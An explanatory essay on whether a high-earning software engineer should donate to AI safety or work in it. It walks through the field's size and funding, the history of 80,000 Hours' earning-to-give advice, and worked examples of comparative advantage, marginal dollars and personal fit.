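# Comparative advantage and personal fit in choosing to fund or do AI safety work

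## Funding AI safety work and doing it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. Someone who wants to help can do some of this work, or can earn money elsewhere and pay others to do it. Talent for research is not enough to decide between them, since a talented researcher may be even better at earning. The choice also depends on who else would take the job and who else would provide the money.

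Suppose a thirty-two-year-old software engineer called Hannah earns $250,000 a year at a large technology company and could give away $75,000 of it without hardship. Her savings would cover two years of living costs. She has read a lot about AI safety and built some small machine-learning projects at weekends, but she has never done research for a living. She could keep her job and donate, or leave and apply for a job in AI safety.

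### The work and the people who do it

A little over half of the field does technical research. Some researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend (alignment), and others study a system's internal computations to work out what it is doing (interpretability). Others test systems for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards to limit the damage if a system misbehaves. Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 Korean newspaper report, gives examples from job adverts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was looking for people to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well the existing defences held.

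In the rest of the field, policy staff write standards, advise legislators and work in public agencies. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll and hiring. Field-builders run the courses and fellowships that bring in new people, and grantmakers read proposals and decide which to fund.

According to the newest count of the whole field, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, some 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. The estimate for 2022 was 400. These totals come from listing organisations and estimating the staff of each, so they miss people who study the same problems in ordinary computer science departments. Some of the staff estimates are too low and others too high. The count lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a member of the group puts the figure nearer eighteen. It lists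 twenty-five at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, but a researcher there thinks that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerns the risks of very advanced AI.

The count is least reliable for the companies, where it includes roughly 105 people across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a separate estimate and concluded that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives her figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at those three companies and xAI, and objects that nobody has defined what counts as a safety job. If 373 is right and replaces the 105, the field has about 1,400 people, a fraction of the number a large hospital employs.

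The field is growing quickly. Segye Ilbo reports a LinkedIn finding that demand for AI safety staff rose 91% in a year, but LinkedIn's category includes people who build safeguards into ordinary products, so it only partly overlaps with the field described here. Training fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more people than the field employed in 2025.

### Who pays, and how a donation becomes working time

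AI companies pay their own safety staff out of revenue and investment. Governments pay for bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which had about 75 people on safety work in the 2025 count, and the European AI Office, which had about 50. Foundations pay for much of the rest. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Individual donors also give, either directly to an organisation or to a fund that chooses for them.

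So a donor can fund only part of the field. Hannah cannot fund another safety researcher at OpenAI, because OpenAI sets its headcount from its own budget. She can fund people at nonprofits, in university groups and on fellowships, but she could in principle work for any employer on the list.

Suppose a donor gives $75,000 to a nonprofit where a researcher costs $150,000 a year in salary, taxes and office space. That pays for six months of research if several other things go right. The nonprofit must find someone worth hiring who would otherwise have done something less useful, and someone senior must have time to supervise them. If the money passes through a foundation, a grantmaker must first read and approve the proposal. Between 30 and 60 people in the world do that job for AI safety, and their teams are too small to look into every promising project. Money can therefore go unspent for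 lack of people, even in a field that could use more funding.

NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a case from August 2026 in which a new project did get funded. Rishub Jain, a former Google researcher, helped start the nonprofit Sampura Research, which raised $6.5 million and secured pledges of another $4.2 million. It plans to combine human reviewers with AI in a system that catches models misbehaving. Donors could fund this only because Jain had left a well-paid job and proposed it. Smaller sums can pay for people's time through stipends. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that take applicants from outside universities and AI companies and pay them, or cover their costs, while they do supervised work.

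### Some terms

*Earning to give* means taking a job mainly for its pay and donating a large part of it. Hannah is earning to give if she keeps her present job for the salary and sends $75,000 a year to a safety nonprofit. *Direct work* means doing AI safety work oneself, including research, policy, operations, field-building and choosing grants. Hannah would be doing direct work if she left her job to build testing software for the nonprofit or to read grant proposals at a foundation.

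A person has an *absolute advantage* at a task if she is better at it than other people are. If Hannah writes better software than the nonprofit's current engineer, she has an absolute advantage over him at writing software. That alone is a poor reason for her to take his job, because it leaves out what she would give up. The *opportunity cost* of a choice is what a person gives up by not taking the best alternative. For Hannah, the opportunity cost of joining the nonprofit includes the $75,000 a year she would stop donating. A person has a *comparative advantage* at a task if her opportunity cost for each unit produced is lower than other people's.

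The *counterfactual impact* of a choice is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. If the nonprofit would have hired someone nearly as good in Hannah's place, she improves its work only by the difference between them. Her impact also includes whatever the other candidate does instead. Similarly, if a donor gives money that a foundation was about to give, little changes at the nonprofit, but the foundation can spend its money on something else.

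*Marginal* means concerning one unit more or less. If a nonprofit has ten staff and a vacancy it cannot afford to fill, its marginal dollar will go toward hiring an eleventh person. A donor's gift therefore helps pay for that hire, even if she pictures it paying for the brilliant founder, who already has a salary.

### How the advice changed

People earned to give long before the phrase existed. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers in the 18th century to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels worked in textile manufacturing partly to support Karl Marx. Both examples appear in *Earning to give* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 as part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time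 and money.

80,000 Hours heavily promoted earning to give in its first years. The movement had begun with people asking where to donate, so its members tended to think that work on the world's problems was short of money. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, became a standard example. He and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about $2 million over thirteen years. 80,000 Hours still illustrates the idea with a salary like his. An engineer earning $250,000 gives away half, and the $125,000 nearly covers the salaries of two chief executives of small nonprofits, at $65,000 each according to a 2012 salary survey. 80,000 Hours adds that Kaufman did not necessarily do more good this way than he would have at a nonprofit, since there may have been no good chief executive available to hire with the money. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on early detection of pandemics, and he now expects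 most of his impact to come from that work.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* argued against the organisation's own earlier emphasis and gave a test for telling the two gaps apart. A cause is short of a certain kind of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than adding money equal to the worker's salary. One example was AI safety, to which Elon Musk had just given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. Two academic centres had raised large grants but might not have been able to fill their posts.

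80,000 Hours argued that employers could not find enough researchers just by raising salaries, because the skills take years to learn and few people were interested in the research. It added that funders cannot easily monitor research on vague questions, so hiring even very able computer scientists who do not care about the problem produces little progress. It also expected the imbalance between money and people to grow. It forecast that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years and that Open Philanthropy might eventually spend $8 billion, while nothing comparable was about to increase the number of people able to use the money.

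The test is less reliable for someone in Hannah's position. It compares a worker's value with her salary at the nonprofit, but when a donor joins the staff, the nonprofit loses her donation, which may be much larger than that salary. Even if the test shows that a field is short of talent, the field may gain more from a particular high earner's money than from her work.

80,000 Hours still recommended earning to give to people who were exceptionally well suited to a very lucrative job, to those already succeeding in one, and to those very unsure which cause to support. The same year, MacAskill asked what share of altruistic graduates of good universities, if they were open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. His answer and those of three others averaged 15%. In 2016 he repeated the figure and worried that the shift away from earning to give might go too far, since only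 about 10% of those attending the movement's main conference planned to do it. He also insisted that the 15% should be the people with the strongest comparative advantage in earning. The figure is the average of four people's guesses about the whole movement, made before most of the present money for AI safety existed, so it is no guide to the right share today.

Many readers took "talent-constrained" to mean that organisations were short of capable people in general and would be glad to hire them. *The career and the community*, an essay from March 2019, describes how talented people, especially recent graduates, then could not find jobs at effective altruist organisations and became disillusioned with the movement. 80,000 Hours had by then published a list of clarifications, and in April 2019 it added a note to the top of the 2015 article warning that the article might mislead on its own.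 Its revised view was that particular problems lack people with particular skills. *The career and the community* argues that "skills" may not be a much safer slogan, because influence often depends as much on credentials and contacts as on skill, and a graduate who focuses only on skills may neglect the other two.

80,000 Hours now calls earning to give an option worth considering, but not typically the best one. It defines the path as taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would have, believing that the job does no harm, and donating part of the salary, typically 20% to 50%, to organizations one thinks are highly effective. Earning to give suits people who fit a high-earning job well and have no equally good opening elsewhere, those who want to build skills for later use, those unsure which problem matters most, and those whose chosen cause lacks money more than people. The no-harm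 condition rules out lucrative but damaging work even where the donations might seem to outweigh the damage. 80,000 Hours once held up Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a model, and it now cites the exchange's collapse and the fraud charges against him as a warning.

Its newest appeal is much less measured. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a transcript of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez (2026) urges listeners who have been waiting for the right moment to move into AI safety now. She used to answer "maybe" when people asked her whether to switch, but she no longer hedges because she thinks AI companies could, within 12 to 18 months, lose control of systems more capable than people. If she is right, Hannah has little time to retrain, and a donation that takes a year to produce a working researcher is worth much less than one that pays somebody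 next month. The urgency affects both of Hannah's options and doesn't settle which she should choose.

80,000 Hours suggests that she ask the organisations she most admires whether they would rather hire her or receive her donation of $75,000 a year. Their answer will depend on how she compares with the other people they could hire and on how much money they already have.

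## Comparative advantage and absolute advantage

The usual way to compare two people across two jobs comes from the English economist David Ricardo's theory of foreign trade. *The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) explains why a country may gain by importing goods that it could make with less labour at home. A footnote applies the same reasoning to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One man is better at both, by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Ricardo thought that both men would gain if the better one made only shoes and the other made only hats.

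Suppose the weaker man can make 30 hats or 30 pairs of shoes in a month. The stronger man can then make 36 hats or 40 pairs of shoes, so he has an absolute advantage in both. For each hat he makes, he gives up about 1.11 pairs of shoes, while the weaker man gives up one pair. The weaker man therefore has a comparative advantage in hats. The stronger man has a comparative advantage in shoes, because he gives up only 0.9 of a hat for each pair, while the weaker man gives up a whole hat.

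If both men divide their month equally between the two trades, together they make 33 hats and 35 pairs of shoes. If the weaker man instead makes hats all month, he makes 30, and the stronger man can make the other three in a twelfth of his month. In the rest of the month, the stronger man makes 36.7 pairs of shoes. Together they still make 33 hats, but they make 1.7 more pairs of shoes, though neither has worked longer or become more skilful.

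Ricardo's test compares two ratios. Person A has a comparative advantage over person B in the first job if

A's output in job 1 ÷ A's output in job 2 > B's output in job 1 ÷ B's output in job 2.

*Beyond Ricardo* (Costinot and Vogel, 2015) presents the theory in this form, with England and Portugal as the producers and cloth and wine as the goods. In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 men for a year to make its cloth and 120 to make the wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. But England's cloth output per man is 1.2 times its wine output per man (120 ÷ 100), while Portugal's is 0.89 times (80 ÷ 90). England therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth. The choice of units doesn't affect the result. For example, counting single shoes instead of pairs would double both producers' shoe figures and leave the comparison unchanged.

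The test works only if people want both goods and output rises in proportion to the time spent, so that a worker who spends a twelfth of a month on hats makes a twelfth of a month's hats. Ruffin shows in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage* that, under these conditions, the price of one good in terms of the other settles between the two countries' cost ratios. At such a price, each country earns most from the good in which it has the comparative advantage.

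Ruffin also finds that 485 of the 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of the law concern a further assumption, that labour and capital cannot move between countries. Ricardo thought that if they could move freely, Portugal should make both the cloth and the wine. Comparative advantage matters when not everyone can go where they would produce most. For people choosing jobs, the obstacle is often the limited number of useful posts.

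### One useful seat in each role

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* applies the idea to two imaginary people, Carlie and Dave, who could each do research or outreach. The table shows the impact each would have in each role, in the same units.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the world can use any amount of either kind of work, and neither kind depends on the other. Then Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. Dave produces 4 in outreach and 1 in research whatever Carlie does, so he can ignore her choice when making his own. Each still has a comparative advantage by Ricardo's test, but it shouldn't affect what they do. It mattered for the shoemaker because customers wanted both shoes and hats, whereas Carlie and Dave want only impact, and both produce more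 of it through outreach.

Carlie's and Dave's choices depend on each other if there are *diminishing returns*, meaning each additional worker in a role adds less than the one before. 80,000 Hours uses the extreme case, in which a second person in a role adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. The *best allocation*, meaning the assignment of people to roles with the largest total impact, therefore puts Dave in research, even though he is worse at research than Carlie is and worse at it than he is at outreach.

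Carlie would lose 5 units of impact by moving from outreach to research, while Dave would lose only 3. If each role has one seat and their impacts add up, the person who loses less by moving to research should take that seat, so Dave should do the research.

Ricardo's test leads to the opposite assignment. For each unit of research, Carlie gives up 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 units of outreach and Dave gives up 4 ÷ 1 = 4. By Ricardo's definition, Dave therefore has the comparative advantage in outreach and Carlie has it in research. If they specialize this way, they produce 2 + 4 = 6 units in total, when the reverse would produce 7 + 1 = 8.

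The cost per unit is misleading here because the seat takes one whole person, so nobody can choose how many units of research to get. Putting Carlie in the seat instead of Dave adds one unit of research and removes three units of outreach, which is a bad exchange if the two are worth the same. Suppose each unit of research were worth *k* times the value in the table. The total would be 7 + *k* with Dave in research and 4 + 2*k* with Carlie there. The totals are equal when *k* is 3, and above that Carlie should do the research. The test of differences therefore requires a judgment about how much research is worth relative to outreach, which Ricardo's test does not.

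The same *k* shows when Ricardo's test does work. Suppose there is no limit on seats and the value of research rises because the world is short of it. Carlie should move to research once 2*k* exceeds 7, or *k* exceeds 3.5, and Dave should follow once *k* exceeds 4. Between those two values Carlie does research and Dave does outreach, which matches the comparison of their ratios. In Ricardo's theory the market price moves into that range by itself, because nobody would make the neglected good until its price had risen.

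80,000 Hours defines a person's comparative advantage as the job in which they have the highest impact when people coordinate. On that definition, Dave's comparative advantage is research. To apply the definition, somebody must first work out the best allocation of people to jobs, and the definition does not help with that. 80,000 Hours calls outreach Dave's *single-player advantage*, the role in which he would have the most impact if nobody else adjusted to his choice. *Personal fit* is how productive a person would be in a role over the long run, relative to the others likely to take it. 80,000 Hours adds that Dave has better personal fit with outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, than with research, where he is 50% as productive. Comparing these percentages is Ricardo's test with the numbers rearranged, so a person who chose by personal fit alone would make the same mistake.

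Two people with identical abilities can still gain by coordinating. If Carlie and Dave would each produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, their ratios are equal, so neither has a comparative advantage. But if each role has useful work for only one person, they should take different jobs, which produces 9 units in total, compared with 7 if both do outreach. It doesn't matter which of them does the research.

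Prices could bring about the best allocation without any discussion. Suppose somebody charged 4 units of impact for the outreach seat in the original example. Carlie would have 3 left after paying, more than the 2 she would produce in research. Dave would have nothing left, so he would choose research, where he could produce 1. Any charge between 3 and 5 has the same effect. In *Koopmans & Beckmann*, a set of course notes on matching workers with firms one to one, Heckman (2023) notes that, in general, more than one set of prices can support the best match. He adds that each firm then needs to know only the wages and what it would produce with each worker. AI safety has no such prices. Salaries there depend on an employer's budget and on what other industries pay, and only loosely on impact. 80,000 Hours notes that if pay did follow social value, people could take the best-paid job without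 estimating their impact.

### When the outputs multiply

Some jobs are worth little without each other. 80,000 Hours gives the example of organising events and marketing them. An event that nobody hears about has no audience, and better events make the marketing more valuable. Economists call such jobs *complementary*. A simple way to model this is to multiply the two outputs instead of adding them.

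If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they now produce 7 × 1 = 7. If they swap, they produce 2 × 4 = 8, so the best allocation is the reverse of the one with separate seats.

Ricardo's test gets this case right, and it is easy to show why. Write Carlie's outputs as C₁ in outreach and C₂ in research, and Dave's as D₁ and D₂. Carlie should do outreach if C₁ × D₂ is larger than C₂ × D₁. Dividing both sides by C₂ × D₂ gives

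C₁ ÷ C₂ > D₁ ÷ D₂,

which is Ricardo's inequality. When outputs multiply, percentages decide. Putting Carlie in research instead of Dave doubles the research, and putting her in outreach instead of him raises the outreach by only 75%. She should go where her percentage lead is larger, as Ricardo's better craftsman should make shoes because he leads by 33% there and by 20% in hats. If Carlie can divide her time, she can improve the total a little further. With Dave in outreach all the time, she does best to spend about a fifth of her time helping him, which brings the total to 8.6.

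The reversal does not appear in the appendix to the 80,000 Hours article, because the appendix gives Dave 3 units in outreach where the main text gives him 4. The appendix covers several *production functions*, which are formulas for turning work into impact, and its conclusion is that Dave should do research even when the outputs multiply. With 3 units, the products are 7 with Dave in research and 6 with him in outreach. Ricardo's test then agrees with the test of differences, because Dave's ratio of 3 is less than Carlie's 3.5. The table below uses the 4 from the main text. R is the pair's combined research and O is their combined outreach.

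| How work becomes impact | Carlie outreach, Dave research | Carlie research, Dave outreach | Both outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| R + O, no limits | 8 | 6 | **11** |
| R + O, one useful seat per role | **8** | 6 | 7 |
| √R + √O | **3.65** | 3.41 | 3.32 |
| R × O | 7 | **8** | 0 |
| R² + O² | 50 | 20 | **121** |

The square roots model gradually diminishing returns, so doubling the research produces 1.4 times the impact. Under that formula, Dave should still do research. The squares model increasing returns, where each hour has more impact when others have already put in many. In that case, both people should do outreach. 80,000 Hours points out that increasing returns could justify leaving one's best role to join somebody exceptional in another.

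The test of differences therefore suits independent jobs that each need one person, such as a nonprofit's vacancies for someone to test models for dangerous abilities and someone to brief legislators on an unrelated bill. Ricardo's test suits jobs that fail without each other, such as teaching a course and finding good applicants for it. Most pairs of jobs lie between the two, and nobody has measured where. Labour economists also distinguish two such principles. In *The Assignment of Workers to Tasks, Wage Distribution, and Technical Change*, Dupuy holds the workers, the tasks and the output of each pairing constant and shows that comparative-advantage models and "scale-of-operations" models still lead to different wages.

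The two tests can disagree only when one person is better at both roles. If Carlie is better at outreach and Dave is better at research, adding and multiplying both put Carlie in outreach and Dave in research. Benjamin Todd describes a similar case from the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and a colleague called Matt each considered either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give, although Todd thinks earning may have been his own single-player advantage.

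80,000 Hours is unsure how much comparative advantage matters in a large group. When thousands of people do similar work, adding or removing one person hardly changes the value of the next, so each person can choose almost as if returns did not diminish. Comparative advantage matters more in a nonprofit with ten staff, where a second head of operations would add little. Even in a large field, though, the balance between donors and the people they fund matters.

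### Who should earn and who should work

To compare direct work with earning to give, 80,000 Hours imagines 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, with new numbers. Each Carlie can either produce 3 units of value in direct work or donate $4 by earning to give. Each Dave can either produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker is paid a $2 salary, which the donations have to cover.

If all the Daves earn to give, they donate $60. That pays for all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give, they donate $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves. Those 40 workers produce 30 + 30 = 60 units. The first arrangement is better, even though the donors are the people who earn less.

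The article compares only these two arrangements, but no other arrangement produces more than 90 units. If all 60 people earned to give, they would donate 30 × $4 + 30 × $2 = $180, and there would be nobody to spend it on. Each person who moves to direct work reduces this pool by the donation they stop making plus the salary they start to receive. A Carlie uses up $4 + $2 = $6, and a Dave uses up $2 + $2 = $4. Carlies therefore produce 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 units for each dollar used up, and Daves produce 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The group should move the Carlies into direct work first, and the money runs out exactly when the thirtieth Carlie has moved.

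The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of people. Let *v* be the value a person would produce in direct work, *e* the amount they would otherwise donate, and *w* the salary they would need, all per year. The group should rank people by *v* ÷ (*e* + *w*) and fill direct roles from the top of the list. Let *m* be the *value of a marginal dollar*, the impact produced by one more dollar given to the work. The rule for one person is then to do direct work if

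*v* > *m*(*e* + *w*).

The right-hand side is the impact the group would get from the next best use of the person's donation and salary. If *v* is smaller than this, the money would achieve more than the person would.

In the example, *m* lies between 0.25 and 0.5. An extra $4 would let one Dave leave his job for paid direct work, which adds 1 unit, or 0.25 per dollar. Losing $6 would force one Carlie back into earning, which removes 3 units, or 0.5 per dollar. For any *m* between those values, 3 is more than 6*m* and 1 is less than 4*m*, so the rule sends the Carlies into direct work and the Daves into earning. The value of a dollar falls as outside money arrives. If a foundation gave this group $60, 15 Daves could join the Carlies and the total would rise to 105 units. If it gave $120, all 60 people could work directly, and further dollars would be worth nothing because nobody would be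 left to hire.

Ranking everybody by *v* ÷ *e*, which is Ricardo's ratio with donations as the second product, can give the wrong order because it leaves out the salary. It happens to give the right order for the Carlies (0.75) and Daves (0.5). But suppose the Daves are replaced by 30 people who each produce 1 unit in direct work or donate $1. Their ratio is 1, so this ranking puts them first for direct work. All 30 then work directly, 20 Carlies donate $80 to pay for them and the other 10 Carlies, and the total is 60 units. If the group puts the Carlies first instead, 25 Carlies work directly, the remaining 5 donate $20, and the 30 others donate $30. The $50 just covers the 25 salaries, and the total is 75 units.

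The newcomers give up very little by leaving their jobs, but each needs a $2 salary and produces a third of what a Carlie does for the same salary. When the cost includes the salary, a unit of value costs $2 from a Carlie and $3 from a newcomer, so the Carlies have the comparative advantage in direct work. Ranking people by *v* ÷ *e* is reliable only if salaries are zero or rise in proportion to what people could donate.

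This version of the example also shows why similar people can rightly make different choices. An extra $6 would move one more Carlie into direct work, so *m* is 0.5 and each Carlie's *v* of 3 equals *m*(*e* + *w*). The group needs 25 Carlies in direct work and 5 earning, and it doesn't matter which Carlies do which.

In *Comparative advantage is not about trade*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Wentworth uses a hospital budget to explain how a single price can guide many separate choices. An administrator has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves a hundred. If he spends the money in the best way, he will buy every option that costs less than some price per life, say $500,000, and reject every option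 that costs more. This price corresponds to the inverse of *m*, since it is in dollars per unit of impact. An administrator who knows the right price can judge each purchase by itself, just as a person who knows *m* can choose without knowing what everybody else can do.

One reader objected that such a price may not exist, for example when a very good option costs more than the whole budget. The objection also applies to careers, because people usually either do direct work or donate, not some of each. Suppose a group has three members. Ann would produce 3 units or donate $4, and the other two would each produce 1.9 units or donate $2. Salaries are $2 as before. Ann has the highest value per dollar used up, at 0.5 against 0.475. If she does direct work, the others donate $4 and her salary takes $2. The group can't use the remaining $2 to hire one of the others, because it would lose that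 person's donation. The total is 3 units. If Ann donates her $4 instead, it covers both of the others' salaries and the total is 3.8. The rule doesn't give this answer for any value of *m*. The problem disappears if someone can work half-time or the group can save the spare money for next year, and it shrinks as the group grows.

### What the rule asks of a high earner

Hannah can apply the rule with her $75,000 a year as *e* and the nonprofit's $150,000 per researcher as *w*. Suppose that a marginal dollar pays for researchers of ordinary ability who would otherwise have done nothing useful for the field, and count a year of such a researcher's work as one unit. Then *m* is 1 ÷ 150,000, and she should do direct work if her *v* exceeds (75,000 + 150,000) ÷ 150,000, or 1.5. She has to be more than 1.5 times as productive as the researcher donors could hire instead of her.

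Someone who would donate nothing needs a *v* of only 1, and someone who could donate $500,000 needs about 4.3. If Hannah took a lower salary and cost the nonprofit $100,000, her threshold would drop to about 1.2. If money were plentiful enough that the next dollar bought half as much research, she should do direct work as long as she is three-quarters as productive as the ordinary researcher. Using these figures requires a guess about *v*, which nobody can observe before she has done the work, and *m* is not much easier to estimate.

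If the nonprofit would otherwise hire somebody else, *v* is Hannah's counterfactual impact rather than her whole output. If she works at an AI company, *w* drops out of the rule because donors do not pay her salary, but the company would probably have filled the post without her.

In these terms, the test that 80,000 Hours proposed in 2015 is whether *v* exceeds *mw*, which leaves out *e*. Hannah can also use the rule to interpret an employer's answer when she asks whether they would rather have her or her $75,000. The rule can be rearranged as *v* ÷ *m* − *w* > *e*. The left-hand side is the donation that would be worth as much to the employer as hiring her and paying her salary. If that is more than she could give, she should take the job. An employer who forgets to subtract her salary will make direct work look better than it is.

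High earning potential doesn't by itself mean that a person should earn to give, though 80,000 Hours says it often hears people reason this way. A high *e* raises the *v* a person needs for direct work to be the better choice, but their *v* may be high enough. The Carlies, for example, are the best earners in their group and should all do direct work. The choice depends on how a person's earning potential and ability compare with those of the other people who might fund the work or do it. 80,000 Hours wrote that some people in direct work could have donated more than $500,000 a year, and that someone with the same earning potential might still have a comparative advantage in direct work.

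High earnings can still be a good reason to earn to give. A Carlie can donate twice as much as a Dave, and both need the same salary for direct work, so her salary plus the donations she gives up come to 1.5 times his. She therefore has to be at least 1.5 times as productive as a Dave to be chosen for direct work before him. If she produced 1.2 units instead of 3, the group would produce 36 units by putting the Carlies into direct work first and 42 by putting the Daves first. The Daves would then do direct work, and most of the Carlies would earn to pay for it.

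Low earnings are not a good reason to do direct work either. The 30 newcomers who could donate only $1 each earned the least in their group, but the group still did best when all of them earned to give. Hannah therefore can't decide based on her $250,000 salary without some idea of how good she would be at direct work compared with the people who already do it.

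## Personal fit for research, policy and support work

To use the rule *v* > *m*(*e* + *w*), Hannah has to guess *v*. She can start by comparing herself with the other people who might do the job. Her personal fit is her long-run productivity divided by their average. If she would eventually produce 9 units a year as a researcher, and the people who usually apply would average 5, her personal fit for research is 9 ÷ 5, or 180%.

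80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit more loosely, as a person's chance of succeeding in a job compared with average. That chance is easier to estimate than a ratio of outputs. But someone with twice the usual chance of success might produce ten times as much as her rivals or only a little more, and Hannah's choice depends on how much more she would produce.

*Relative fit* is how good a person would be in a role compared with other members of the same community, in this case people who already want to work on AI safety. The two can differ a lot. A good philosopher may stand out among applicants for university jobs but look ordinary among effective altruists, because the movement attracts many strong philosophers. 80,000 Hours had no survey data, but its impression was that software engineering and mathematics were also common skills in the movement, which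 would lower Hannah's relative fit.

*Personal fit*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that personal fit measures absolute advantage. Relative fit does too, but it compares a person with a narrower group. Suppose a nonprofit has one vacancy in research and one in operations. Hannah and Ben are the only members of the community looking for a job, and each could fill either vacancy. The table gives their yearly impact in each role.

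| | Research | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 5 | 4 |
| Hannah | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 24 | 18 |

Hannah's personal fit is 180% for research and 150% for operations. Compared with Ben, her relative fit is 38% for research and 33% for operations. Both measures favour research, but the pair produces 9 + 18 = 27 units if she does research and Ben does operations, and 24 + 6 = 30 if they swap. Her comparative advantage is therefore in operations, where the nonprofit loses 12 units by having her do the work instead of Ben, compared with 15 in research.

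### The rough formula

80,000 Hours combines these ideas in a formula that it calls very rough:

long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit).

*Career capital* means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that help a person later. *Role impact* is how much good a job does when an average person holds it.

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, which the organisation stopped updating in 2023, multiplies an option's average impact by personal fit to estimate a person's own impact, and treats career capital the same way. Adding the two products gives (career capital + role impact) × personal fit. For impact this is nearly true by definition, since 5 units times 180% is the 9 units that Hannah would produce. For career capital it is an assumption, since even a mediocre researcher who spends two years at a famous laboratory has its name on her CV.

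The additions are harder to defend. Adding contacts to impact requires deciding how much future impact a contact is worth, and 80,000 Hours doesn't suggest a value. It also gives personal fit and relative fit equal weight, although it argues in the same article that comparison with the community matters only to the extent that other members would change their plans in response. Giving relative fit more weight the more willing they are to adjust would be more consistent with that argument.

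The formula also gives Hannah the wrong answer. If both jobs offer the same career capital and we ignore it, research scores 5 × (1.8 + 0.38) = 10.9 and operations scores 4 × (1.5 + 0.33) = 7.3. No improvement in Ben's research could change the order, because the formula leaves out what Ben would do instead. If he produced 1,000 units a year as a researcher, Hannah's relative fit for research would fall almost to zero, but her score for it would still be 9. The formula also attributes the whole impact of the job to a person of average fit, even if the employer could easily have hired somebody just as good.

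Comparative advantage works better as a list of things to think about. 80,000 Hours advises people to start from the role in which they would have the most impact alone, and to adjust only when they learn something about the alternatives open to others. Someone can find out how they compare with other people in one job, but to find their comparative advantage they would also need to know how good those people are at everything else those people might do.

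### How much people differ at the same job

With the earlier figures, Hannah should do direct work only if she would be at least 1.5 times as productive as an ordinary researcher whom donors could fund. How hard that is depends on how much productivity varies among people in the same job.

Daniel and Todd describe *How much does performance differ between people?* as a shallow review of the research. Their figures for ordinary jobs come from a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, which pooled the results of many studies. Their best figures for research come from Sinatra and colleagues' 2016 study of 2,887 physicists with long careers, which used more than 450,000 papers published between 1893 and 2010. The table gives output at each percentile as a multiple of the median person's, estimated from curves fitted to the data.

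| | 80th percentile | 90th | 99th | Share of the total from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| Output in middling jobs, such as cook | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.7% |
| Physicists' ability (citations per paper, without luck) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.1% |
| Papers written by physicists | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4.0% |
| Physicists' total citations | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.2% |

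Sinatra and colleagues treat a paper's citations as the scientist's ability, which stays the same throughout a career, multiplied by luck, which changes with each paper. Luck accounts for most of the difference between single papers, but it averages out over a career. Total citations vary more than ability does because an able scientist who also writes many papers gains from both.

If safety research resembled physics, Hannah would need to be near the 80th percentile of researchers to reach 1.5 times the median, whether the measure is ability or papers written. That is demanding but not extraordinary. The comparison is loose, though, because the physicists had all published at least ten papers over at least twenty years. The table therefore leaves out people who tried physics and quit, and people entering a field probably differ more than these physicists do. Citations also measure attention,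 and a test that a company uses on its models but doesn't publish gets no citations.

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, suggests that someone who moves from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like scientific research could expect several times the output. The citation data for physicists don't support this. Physicists at the 90th percentile have 1.5 times the total citations of those at the 80th, and on the same curve those at the 95th have only about twice as many as those at the 80th. These figures also include the effects of luck, which can't guide a career choice. The claim fits startups better. Among companies backed by the investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than four-fifths of the total value.

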